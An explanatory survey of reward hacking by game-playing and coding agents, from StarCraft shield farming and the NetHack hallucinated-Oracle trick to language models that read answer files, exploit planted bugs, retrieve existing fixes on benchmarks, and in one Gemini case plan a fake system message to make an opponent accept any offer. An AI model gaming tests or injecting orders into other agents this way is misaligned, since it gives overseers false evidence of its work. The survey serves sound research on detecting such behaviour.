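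Another option is to reward kills instead of damage, since a dead Zealot has no shield to regrow. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) includes such a reward in its experiments on SMAX, a related set of battles that still rewards damage by default. But agents then get feedback less often, and frequent feedback was the reason for rewarding damage.

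Not every surprising strategy was a loophole. In another battle, six Zealots face 24 small, fast Zerglings, and the benchmark's designers expected agents to block a narrow passage. The MA-Trace agents instead sent one or two Zealots to draw most of the Zerglings away and die, while the others hid in a corner. The survivors then attacked the waiting Zerglings from behind. The strategy exploited how easily the opponent was lured, but the agents still won by fighting, as the designers intended.

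### Letting the game's own AI fight

Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, described a different exploit to Dharna and colleagues. In early experiments, the team trained agents without any reward for damage or kills. The rewards went up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over the units and fought the battle quite well.

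In the published benchmark, the built-in AI also commands the enemy. If that was already true in the early experiments, the built-in AI controlled both armies after the handoff. With equal armies, the agents' side should then win about half the time, which would be a big improvement for agents that had barely learned to aim. Leaving the area is also much easier to learn than coordinating several units in a fight.

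Shield farming came from a flaw in the score, because agents received reward repeatedly for damage that brought them no closer to victory. In the handoff, the score measured victories, as the researchers wanted, but a flaw in the environment let something other than the agents win them. Rewarding only victories would have prevented shield farming, but it did not prevent the handoff.

The handoff, in which the built-in AI won battles for the agents, was also harder to detect than shield farming. Shield farming eventually produced a gap between reward and win rate, but the handoff raised both, so someone had to watch the agents play to notice it.

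The team changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Samvelyan and colleagues describe a related precaution in the published benchmark. StarCraft II units normally shoot back automatically when attacked. The researchers replaced the agents' units with copies that lack this reflex because they wanted the agents to work out their own tactics.

It isn't clear which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues say the handoff came after the shield patch, but Foerster remembers it from the first experiments without the extra rewards.

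### Stopping the fireballs in an imitation of Doom

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent in a machine-learned imitation of Doom. The task came from the Take Cover scenario, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The agent's reward was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 rounds of the real game with a player that moved at random. They used the recordings to train one neural network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next set of numbers from the player's move. The second network also predicted whether the player would die. Together, the two networks could simulate the game by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. The agent then trained entirely in this simulation.

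In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs in some rounds. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither is possible in the real game.

The imitation had learned only what tends to happen when a player moves at random. An agent that moves with a purpose can reach situations that were rare in the recordings, where the predictions are often wrong, and benefit from the errors. This agent also had the advantage of receiving the prediction network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player see the game engine's memory.

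Survival was a sensible reward for this task, so the flaw was again in the environment. But this time the faulty rule was a by-product of training rather than something a programmer had written, so there was no single line of code to correct.

To discourage such exploits, the researchers made the imitation less predictable by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. At a higher temperature, fireballs move more erratically, and a trick that depends on one exact prediction is less likely to work. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 rounds of the real game.

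| Temperature | Average steps survived in the imitation | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game. The agent trained at the lowest temperature did slightly worse, although its score in the imitation was almost perfect.

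This result resembles the fireball trick but has a different cause. At a temperature of 0.10, the imitation's monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, so the agent didn't need to trick them and couldn't learn to dodge.

The best agent, trained at a randomness setting of 1.15, survived for about 31 seconds in the real game, well above the 750 steps that count as solving the task. It did better there than in the imitation, which the added randomness had made harder than Doom itself. An agent trained at 1.30 had more consistent results but survived for less time on average. Individual rounds varied a lot, so the exact best setting is uncertain.

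### Did Quake III bots learn to make peace?

In a popular story about Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooter, computer-controlled players fought each other for years and learned to stop. HuffPost UK's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War* traces the story to a 2011 thread on the message board 4chan, where someone claimed to have set up a server with 16 bots in about 2007, forgotten about it, and returned four years later to find them standing still. These bots are opponents that come with the game, not farming bots.

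The story later spread through Reddit and reached the press in July 2013. PCR's *Game's bots evolved to do absolutely nothing after four years* (2013) repeats a claim that each bot had built up a 512 MB file of learned tactics. *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?* (Crookes, 2013) retells the claim that when the player joined the match and shot a bot, all the bots ran for their weapons and killed the player, but still didn't attack each other. The coverage took all of these details from the original thread.

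Several reports explained the ceasefire by saying that the bots learn as they play. T3's *Quake 3 Arena player leaves bots for 4 years*, for example, says that they adapt to find the best way to survive and kill. But *The Quake III Arena Bot* (van Waveren, 2001), a Delft University of Technology thesis by the programmer who created the bots, had described them in detail years earlier. It states that the bot characters "do not change during gameplay". Each character always has the same style and level of skill.

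During a match, the bots keep track of their own position, their weapons and the opponents they can see, and in team games they remember orders. This information covers only the current match. Their preferences come from tables of numbers written in advance. One such table raises a bot's preference for the lightning gun if it has plenty of ammunition and the enemy is within range. Van Waveren considered using neural networks to choose weapons and items but decided against it, partly because training them takes a long time.

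The thesis describes one process that resembles learning. To tune the tables, a developer can run many high-speed duels between about ten bots and rank the bots, for example by wins. The process then combines the preferences of two high-ranking bots, changes the result slightly at random, and gives it to a low-ranking bot. After many repetitions, the preferences shift towards whatever the ranking favours. This process does not run during ordinary matches, and ranking by wins would not reward bots that stop fighting.

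If the bots really did stand still, a software fault is a more likely reason. Graeme Devine, whom Crookes describes as the game's designer, suggested a rounding problem, because computers store very large numbers less precisely. After four years, or about 126 million seconds, a clock counting seconds in the common 32-bit floating-point format could advance only in eight-second jumps, which could easily paralyse a bot that has to react in a fraction of a second. This doesn't explain why the bots would suddenly recover when a player shot at them, but there is no good evidence that they did.

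DeepMind trained 30 agents to play Quake III by having them compete at capture the flag. PCGamesN's *Google trained AI for four years to beat the best Quake 3* reports that they could reliably beat some of the best human players. The agents trained on procedurally generated maps, so they couldn't rely on memorising one layout.

Learned agents seem to have found few well-documented loopholes in shooters recently, and the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues still uses the Doom agent of 2018 as its example. Some newer research on reward hacking uses text games instead. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in such games so that software can reliably check whether an agent has used one. Researchers then don't have to watch every game, as Foerster's team had to watch its StarCraft battles. But a check for planted loopholes would not have caught the shield farming, which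 the designers hadn't foreseen.

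## Learned agents in NetHack, Minecraft and Pokémon Red

The StarCraft II battles were short, but a full game of NetHack, Minecraft or Pokémon Red takes hours. Researchers training agents on such long games usually have to reward intermediate steps, and agents have found loopholes in those rewards too. The cases here date from 2021 to 2023. Dharna and colleagues retold them in 2026, with some details that the original papers left out.

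### Why researchers reward intermediate steps

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon about 50 levels deep and carry it back out. The dungeon is different in every game, death is permanent, and winning takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

Software can easily detect a win, so a reward given only for winning would be accurate, but an agent that never wins would learn nothing from it. Suppose a task takes 30 correct choices in a row, with two options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If it receives a reward after each correct choice, it can learn the first one within a few attempts and then move on to the second.

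When a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it, the agent can't easily tell which of its many actions helped. In Pokémon Red, a role-playing game about catching and training creatures, an agent may act tens of thousands of times before it beats a gym leader and earns a badge. To get past a small tree that blocks the way, the player has to teach a Pokémon the move "cut" and use it in front of the tree, but nothing about learning the move shows that it will matter later.

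Intermediate rewards solve these problems but replace the real goal with a proxy. Potential-based shaping, described for CoastRunners, would be safer, but progress in games this varied is hard to measure with a single number.

### Camping in the NetHack Challenge

Entrants in a 2021 competition wrote or trained programs to win NetHack. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, explain that the organisers ranked entries by games won and broke ties by median score. No program came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking.

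NetHack's score rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. A high score usually reflects good play, and human wins average 6.98 million points. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can.

The best program had a median score of 5,300, just above beginner level. It did much better with strong characters. About one in 20 of its games with a Valkyrie, a sturdy fighter, passed 30,000 points or reached the tenth dungeon level, though usually not both.

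According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents "learned to 'camp'" on early levels, where they repeatedly killed monsters instead of heading for the amulet. "Learned" is misleading for at least some of them, because people wrote the top three programs by hand, and Hambro and colleagues describe the camping as an intentional restriction. RAPH, the best entry with a neural network, used the network only for fighting and followed hand-written rules to explore. Its results also show that it was restricted to the first level.

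Scoring by the median gave teams a reason to keep weak characters alive near the surface, even though many then starved because they ran out of food to find. Each program had to play many kinds of character, including weak ones such as tourists and healers, who die quickly further down. Suppose five games score 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 20,000. The median is 5,000, and it would still be 5,000 if the best game had reached a million. Raising the second-worst game from 2,000 to 6,000, however, lifts the median to 6,000. Some programs also ended a game once its score was high enough, to save time for the rest of the 4,096 games in each evaluation.

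Like the operators of farming bots, the teams could profit from a loophole, because a share of $20,000 in prizes depended on the score.

Agents trained on the score don't necessarily camp. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that an agent trained on the score alone rushed downwards, because new levels brought points and more gold. It didn't spend enough time growing stronger and ran into monsters it couldn't handle. So the camping probably came from the score, the median and the weak characters combined. Hambro and colleagues suggest that future contests reward specific achievements on the way to winning.

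### Hallucinating the Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues designed Motif to give a NetHack agent some common sense about what counts as progress. Motif takes this common sense from Llama 2, a language model that never plays the game.

NetHack sometimes displays a short message, such as "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from earlier games and had Llama 2 compare about 500,000 pairs, choosing the one that suggested better play or neither. They then trained a second model to assign each message a number r, so that

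P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

For example, if r is one point higher for message a than for message b, the model predicts that Llama 2 prefers a 73% of the time. In the last step, a reinforcement learning agent received each message's r value as a reward when the message appeared, with or without the game's own reward.

The researchers ignored the lower-rated half of the messages. To stop the agent from earning unlimited reward by triggering the same message repeatedly, they divided the reward for each remaining message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game. The second appearance earns an eighth of the first reward and the third a twenty-seventh. The total for one message never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward, because 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds up to about 1.20. Without this rule, the agent got stuck in endless loops, seeking armour and weapons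 it had no command to use.

A Motif agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences scored higher than an agent trained on the score itself. The researchers then tried a much harder task, finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The game's own reward was 50 points for reaching her and nothing before that. Earlier methods had made no real progress without recordings of human play, but an agent trained on both the game's reward and Llama 2's preferences succeeded in about 30% of games. Dharna and colleagues give 40%, perhaps from a later version of the paper.

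The researchers saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees each monster as a randomly chosen creature that keeps changing. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without attacking. If the character survived long enough, the monster would look like the Oracle.

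The task software checked whether a nearby creature looked like the Oracle. This normally works because only the Oracle looks like that. But hallucination changes how creatures look to the player without changing the creatures themselves, so the software declared the task complete when another creature looked like the Oracle.

The trick depends on luck. A reader commenting on the researchers' blog post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, estimated that the agent would need about 137 turns next to a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, or roughly a 1 in 380 chance per turn. The reader doubted that a weak character could survive that long, and wondered whether the software checked only for the @ symbol, which the Oracle shares with about 80 other creatures. If so, the chance would be about one in five per turn, and two turns would be enough to reach 30%. But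 then the agent could have just stood next to a shopkeeper on the second or third level. Klissarov and colleagues write that the monster must appear as the Oracle.

The researchers closed the loophole by counting a success only if the character was sober. Motif agents could still solve this version, though less often.

An agent trained only on the 50 points didn't find the trick, and neither did one trained only on Llama 2's preferences, which explored and fought much as a person might. The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that are harmless separately can cause bad behaviour together.

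Llama 2's preferences kept the agent alive and fighting long enough to meet a yellow mold. They may also have encouraged it to eat corpses. Two of the messages with the highest rewards offered the player a corpse to eat, one of a sewer rat and one of a rothe (a kind of wild beast). The researchers don't make this connection.

The trick also depended on the wording of the instructions to Llama 2. The researchers tried a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, in which they wrote "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked for comments on uncertainty. With that prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle.

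### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

Minecraft players dig up materials and craft them into tools for collecting better materials. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that sees only the screen and plays with a virtual keyboard and mouse.

OpenAI first paid people to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. From these recordings, one model learned to work out from a video which keys the player was pressing. OpenAI used it to label about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then trained a second model, called the foundation model, to imitate the players in them.

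They next used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, starting from nothing. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent received a reward for each item that a player would need on the way, including these:

| Item | Reward for each | Number rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 |
| Planks | 1/20 | 20 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
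| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 |
| Iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | No limit |

The limits stopped the agent from earning more and more for planks alone. A complete set of items, including three diamonds and one diamond pickaxe, was worth 40 points.

The researchers knew that these rewards could mislead an agent. Once an agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get stone is to dig straight down, leaving the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a table again to make a stone pickaxe, so it does better if it picks the table up first.

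According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found a loophole in the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on a recipe and closes the inventory before the ingredients have moved into place, the finished item appears in the inventory. The player spends no materials but can't use the item. Minecraft doesn't count this as crafting, but the reward function treated it as obtaining the item. A reward based on the game's count of crafted items would presumably have avoided the problem.

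A phantom crafting table earned the agent one point, the same as a real one. But a player has to place a table and use it to make a wooden pickaxe, and needs the pickaxe to mine stone. An agent that makes only phantom tables can earn a point each for its logs, planks, sticks and table, but then cannot make the tools needed for most of the other 36 points.

The same thing did not happen with OpenAI's early-game model. This was the foundation model trained further on videos with titles such as "let's play episode 1", in which people start in a new world and soon make a table and simple tools. Before any reinforcement learning, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model. The researchers think this made it more likely to craft a real table and discover its use. Once an agent regularly reaches the later items, a phantom table loses it more reward than it gains.

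After reinforcement learning, the agent that started from the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of their games and a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

The accounts disagree about how far the other agent got. Dharna and colleagues report that it couldn't learn the steps needed for a pickaxe, which the researchers blamed mainly on phantom crafting. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that the agent learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, and failed only at smelting the ore into ingots. It must have had real pickaxes to get that far, so Dharna and colleagues may be describing an earlier experiment. The paper suggests that the agent failed at smelting because the foundation model was too unlikely to try it. Some of the furnaces may also have been phantoms, which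 the agent couldn't have used.

### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

The programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red in a project that *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to 2023. He wanted the agent to explore, so an early version of the reward function gave it points for new screens.

The software kept a collection of shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at every step. If the screen differed from every stored screenshot by more than a set threshold, the software rewarded the agent and added the screen to the collection.

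At first this worked, and the agent soon left its starting room and went outside. But then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and people walked around. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that these movements kept combining in ways that counted as new, and that collecting rewards from them was much easier than walking to the next town.

Even a few moving things can produce many different screens. If the flowers have 4 animation frames, the water has 8, and each of two townspeople can stand in 20 places, a player can see 4 × 8 × 20 × 20 = 12,800 different screens from the same spot.

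The agent could earn the reward for each screen only once. This rule would have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling, but it didn't help in Pokémon Red, because screens that the software had never stored kept appearing in the town.

Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. For example, if the animations change 3% of a picture and a new area changes 60%, a threshold of 2% rewards both, while a threshold of 10% rewards only the new area. With the higher threshold, the agent began to explore the rest of the map. If the threshold were too high, the agent could presumably go unrewarded for reaching a new place that looks like an old one.

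Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an agent that seeks surprises and gets stuck in front of a television showing random noise. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent registering only the presence of flowers, and not their exact pixels, would have avoided getting stuck. They add that it might then find another source of endless novelty at that higher level of abstraction.

Dropping the novelty reward creates another problem. *PokeRL* (2026) reports that agents with no record of where they have been keep returning to areas they have already explored.

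### Does prior knowledge make loopholes easier to find?

The Pokémon agent found its loophole with no knowledge of how people play, whereas the Motif agent had human knowledge through its reward and the Minecraft agent had it through imitation. Dharna and colleagues conclude that such knowledge can "supercharge" reward hacking. The Motif case supports this, since the agent without Llama 2's help never discovered the hallucination trick. But that agent made no real progress by legitimate means either, so its failure to find the trick is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do.

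In Minecraft, some prior knowledge made the loophole reachable, and more made the intended route easier. An agent that started with random behaviour earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The foundation model had learned enough to find the phantom table, while the early-game model, which had practised the first steps most, avoided it.

This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever an agent already does at least occasionally. Suppose an agent makes a real table in one game out of 1,000 and a phantom table in one out of 100. Each earns one point, so the agent initially gets ten times as much reward from phantom tables. If extra practice raises the rate of real tables to one game in 20, the agent gets five times as much reward from real tables as from phantom ones, even before it uses the real ones to make anything.

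Whether an agent can unlearn a loophole also depends on the rewards that come after it. An agent with a phantom table loses the later rewards, so further training can teach it to stop. The Oracle task ended as soon as the software detected an Oracle, so the hallucinating agent had nothing more to gain from finding the real one.

The evidence is thin. OpenAI trained each version of its Minecraft agent only once, and its explanation for the phantom tables is a hypothesis. Klissarov and colleagues compared only two wordings of the prompt on the Oracle task. Still, both prompts went to the same language model, with the same knowledge of NetHack, and only one led to the trick, so the amount of prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

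In Motif, prior knowledge also made the agent exploit one loophole less often. A NetHack character starts with a pet, such as a kitten or a little dog, which helps in fights. Killing it earns points, and a dead pet can't take later kills away from the player. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences did so in 33.4%, although this figure varied widely between training runs. This second agent still got a higher score. But when the researchers told Llama 2 to prefer combat, the resulting reward began to favour attacking the pet.

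## Language-model agents that play RuneScape and text games

The agents in NetHack, Minecraft and Pokémon Red learned which buttons to press. A language-model agent can instead write a program that plays the game, as people who make farming bots do. In 2026 one project had language models write such programs for a copy of the online game RuneScape. Another planted loopholes in text games and recorded which models used them.

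### Writing bots for RuneScape

RuneScape is a role-playing game from the British company Jagex. Characters earn separate experience points (XP) for each skill they train, such as fishing, smithing or magic. *RuneBench*, a 2026 benchmark by the programmer Max Bittker, tests how well language-model agents can write code that earns XP.

A RuneBench agent reads the state of the game, writes a short piece of code, runs it, and uses the result to decide what to write next. It also has a folder of guides from the game's wiki on skills, items, quests and character locations. In the published version it has at most half an hour, whereas Thurman took three months to write the program behind his Ultima Online fleet.

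The agents use a toolkit called *RS-SDK*, which includes a private server that imitates the 2004 version of RuneScape. The server is separate from Jagex's and meant only for bots, so they don't take resources from human players, and no company is trying to ban them. Characters level up faster than in the original game and can run without tiring, and the random events that once interrupted bots are turned off. Chat is also off by default, because another bot's messages could contain a scam or instructions meant to hijack the language model.

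Bittker's *rs-bench*, an earlier description of the benchmark, lists two kinds of task. In the experience tasks, the agent had 10 or 30 minutes to gain as much XP as possible in one of 16 skills. In the three gold tasks, it had 15 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to collect as many coins as possible by any strategy. The server ran at eight times normal speed, so two hours gave the agent 16 hours of game time. A script then read the score from the game itself.

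Bittker's *runebench* lists 32 tasks in version 1.0. They cover the same 16 skills, with 15 or 30 minutes for each, and no longer include the gold tasks. Bittker warns that comparisons between models are noisy because the game is complex and the number of runs is small. A narrow lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### From total XP to the best 15 seconds

Bittker originally scored agents by the total XP they gained. The winning strategies were often simple grinds with as few interruptions as possible, because an agent that stopped to explore lost time. Bittker wanted exploration and more interesting strategies, so he changed the score to the highest rate of XP gain in any 15-second window.

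The two measures can rank agents differently, as an invented example shows. A 30-minute task contains 120 windows of 15 seconds. One agent catches shrimp from start to finish and earns 100 XP per window. A second agent spends 20 minutes reading guides, buying better equipment and walking to a distant fishing spot, then earns 250 XP per window for the last 10 minutes.

| | Shrimp catcher | Explorer |
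|---|---|---|
| XP in the first 20 minutes | 8,000 | 0 |
| XP in the last 10 minutes | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Total XP | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Best 15 seconds | 100 | 250 |

The explorer beats the shrimp catcher on the best window but loses on total XP, the old measure, because it ran out of time. With ten more minutes, it would have 20,000 XP to the shrimp catcher's 16,000 and would win on both measures.

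So the new measure can partly replace a longer test, which helps because Bittker considers the benchmark's long running time its biggest remaining problem. He tried shorter tasks, but they penalised models that read for many minutes before acting and models that produce text slowly.

The change also removes the reward for repetition, because a second window at the same rate adds nothing to a RuneBench score. Guild Wars 2 only reduces that reward, through diminishing returns that make the tenth run of a dungeon worth less than the first. Bittker was pleased with the results and called the models "incredible optimizers". The winning runs used many locations and methods as the characters levelled up.

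### What the new measure could reward by mistake

An agent scored on its best 15 seconds can raise its score without training any faster overall, for example by saving up its rewards. In RuneScape, burying bones trains the Prayer skill. Suppose an agent can collect two bones in 15 seconds but can bury twelve in the same time. If it buries each bone as it finds it, its best 15 seconds include about two burials. If it fills its bag first and then buries the bones one after another, its best 15 seconds include twelve, so its score is about six times as high for the same number of bones.

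A human player has shown how far this can go. PC Gamer's *MMO player grinds god-awful minigame tokens for 8 years* describes someone who saved the rewards from an obstacle course for eight years and handed them all in at once. This gave the player 178 million XP in the Agility skill in less than a minute, at a rate of 10.8 billion per hour. At that rate, the best 15-second window would contain 45 million XP. Averaged over the eight years, day and night, the player gained about 2,500 XP per hour. (Agility is not among RuneBench's 16 skills, so its agents can't score with this particular trick.)

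Quests could have a similar effect, since some give a lot of XP on completion. An agent that finishes one scores very well in that window, even if it hasn't found a good way to train the skill.

The new measure can also reward luck. Suppose one activity reliably yields 100 XP per window, while another has a 1% chance of yielding 1,000 XP in each window and otherwise yields nothing. The second averages only 10 XP per window, but over 120 windows it has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) of succeeding at least once, which gives the agent ten times the reliable activity's score.

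In other cases it may be unclear whether an agent has found a loophole or a good technique. RuneScape's server processes actions in steps of 0.6 seconds, called ticks. Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Tick manipulation* explains that players can make some actions take fewer ticks by performing certain actions in the right order and at the right moment. Most of these methods are "technically glitches", according to the wiki, and many players avoid them because they require so much clicking. A script could automate the clicking. If the 2004 server has the same glitches, an agent could use them to raise its score, and Bittker would face the kind of question that Blizzard faced over Blackmaw Hold.

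All of this is hypothetical, as there seem to be no documented cases of a RuneBench agent exploiting the new measure or a bug in the server. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because Bittker examined batches of runs to find failures and missing features so that he could improve the toolkit, and a run that exploits the score looks like a success.

### Planting loopholes in text games

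*Hack-Verifiable Environments* planted loopholes in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku, Battleship and a negotiation over a used car. Software recorded each time an agent used a loophole. Besides playing the game, the agent could look through mostly harmless files on a simulated computer.

The loopholes in single-player games were either files containing the answer, such as the secret word in Wordle, or bugs in the game's code, which the agent could read. The altered Wordle accepted guesses that were too short and filled in the missing letters from the secret word, so a one-letter guess gave away the other four. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, a bug let the player put a large disk on a smaller one. The altered Sudoku accepted zeros and ignored them when it checked for a win.

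In two-player games, the agent could find a file containing its opponent's private instructions. It could also find and write to a file that the game showed the opponent every turn.

Twelve models each played every game in five series of three playthroughs, and they remembered earlier playthroughs in the same series. The hack rate is the share of series in which a model used a loophole at least once.

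| Loophole | Average hack rate | Highest hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a bug | 34.8% | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Reading the answer | 12.7% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Writing to the opponent | 3.8% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest average exploitation rate across the four loopholes, at 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, at 28.5%. But models that avoided one loophole often used another. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file, yet it exploited bugs in 28% of series. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs the least, at 8%, but did most of the tampering with opponents, for which the other eleven models averaged 1.3%.

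The samples are small. Five games had planted bugs, so each model played 25 series with them, and Gemini's 8% means two series.

Some of the recorded bug exploits may also be accidents. The researchers point out that a child who has just learned Tower of Hanoi will occasionally put a large disk on a small one, and a weak model may make the same kind of mistake. Gemma 4 31B fits this explanation. It had the lowest win rate of any model when it wasn't hacking, and it triggered bugs in 36% of series but never used any of the other loopholes.

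Reading the answer reliably helped models win. The bugs helped less consistently, because models sometimes found one but failed to use it to win.

### When models used the loopholes

The researchers ran further experiments with five of the models. In one, they made the games harder, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. Most models used loopholes more often as the difficulty increased.

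Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer file every time when their instructions said where it was, but never when they had to look for it.

Models hacked less when told to follow the rules, and less again when told not to use hacks or unintended behaviour, but the rate didn't fall to zero. Pressure had little effect, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less when told that another model would replace them if they lost.

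In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered all of them. They often needed several games to find the answer file, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. The researchers call hacking "addictive" and take the repetition as evidence that it is deliberate. Memory alone may explain the repetition, since a model that knows where the answer is no longer has to search for it. Still, the later uses are unlikely to be accidents.

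The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence that at least some of the hacks were deliberate. Before making illegal moves in Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o3 wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily." Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about exploiting the same bug to finish in far fewer moves.

In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the bug with short guesses but decided against using it because that would break the rules. With one guess and nine possible words left, it then searched for where the game stored the secret word.

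Gemini also used both of the two-player loopholes in a game about splitting $2. In one case, it read its opponent's instructions and learned that the opponent needed only 50 cents for the bus, less than the opponent had claimed. Gemini accused it of lying and proposed to keep $1.50. In another case, Gemini planned to write a fake system message ordering the opponent to accept any offer, even $0.

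Whether opening an answer file is cheating depends on what the agent was told. The standard Wordle instructions mentioned the files and said that looking through them didn't use up a turn, but didn't forbid reading the answer. The researchers left this open on purpose, since real tasks rarely list everything an agent must not do. But a model that reads an available file under these instructions has done something less clearly wrong than a model that tampers with its opponent after being told to follow the rules.

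### Reward hacking in coding and engineering

Outside games, researchers have mostly studied reward hacking in agents that write software. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs from public projects. The agent receives the project as it was before the fix, and its work counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Since programmers have already fixed the bug, their fix may still be in the project's history or on the internet.

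Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, found that in 63% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor cut off access to the project history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

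The two results for Opus suggest that it often looked up answers it didn't need. If the 63% applies to the run that scored 87.1%, the model retrieved the fix in about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 percentage points without the fixes, so it could apparently have solved around three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested what models do when there is no answer to find. The 20 tasks came from three large software projects, with the later history removed and the internet blocked. Eight models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, each tried every task three times. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model searched for the existing fix or for hidden tests. The two exceptions were among the easier tasks, and one was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. As in the text games, models tended to look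 for shortcuts more often on harder tasks.

Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same tasks for comparison and found essentially no attempts. This result and Cursor's do not necessarily conflict, because the two audits measured different things. Cursor counted solutions that came from an available fix, while Gui counted searches in a place where no fix was available and excluded routine browsing of a project's history. Opus may use an answer it comes across during ordinary work but not go looking for one. Some of Gui's positive cases may also have been innocent, because programmers have legitimate reasons to look at the other software on a computer.

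Gui thinks the models learned to search for answers during training, in environments that leaked them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, found a similar problem while training a language model on several kinds of task. In one early run, the model copied code from a leftover reference solution in 12.33% of its attempts at one type of programming task, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. A good part of the training signal therefore reinforced looking for the solution. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. Neither study tested whether a model trained with such leaks keeps searching after they are gone, so Gui's explanation is plausible but unproven.

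Much lower rates are possible when agents cannot access the answers. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The final tests ran separately from the agent's workspace, on cases the agent had never seen. Language models read all 2,912 attempts, and people checked each suspected exploit, confirming 38 (1.3%). Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3% (11 of 208 attempts). Only eight of the 38 exploits earned any reward, and no attempt to tamper with the grading raised a score.

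By contrast, Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, deliberately left natural shortcuts in the tasks, such as skipping a check or guessing the answer from nearby information. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and varied sharply with how the models were trained.

These percentages don't establish a general rate of reward hacking. Cursor's 63% is a share of successful solutions on a benchmark where answers were accessible, while the 1.3% from Cole and colleagues is a share of all attempts on a benchmark designed to keep answers inaccessible.

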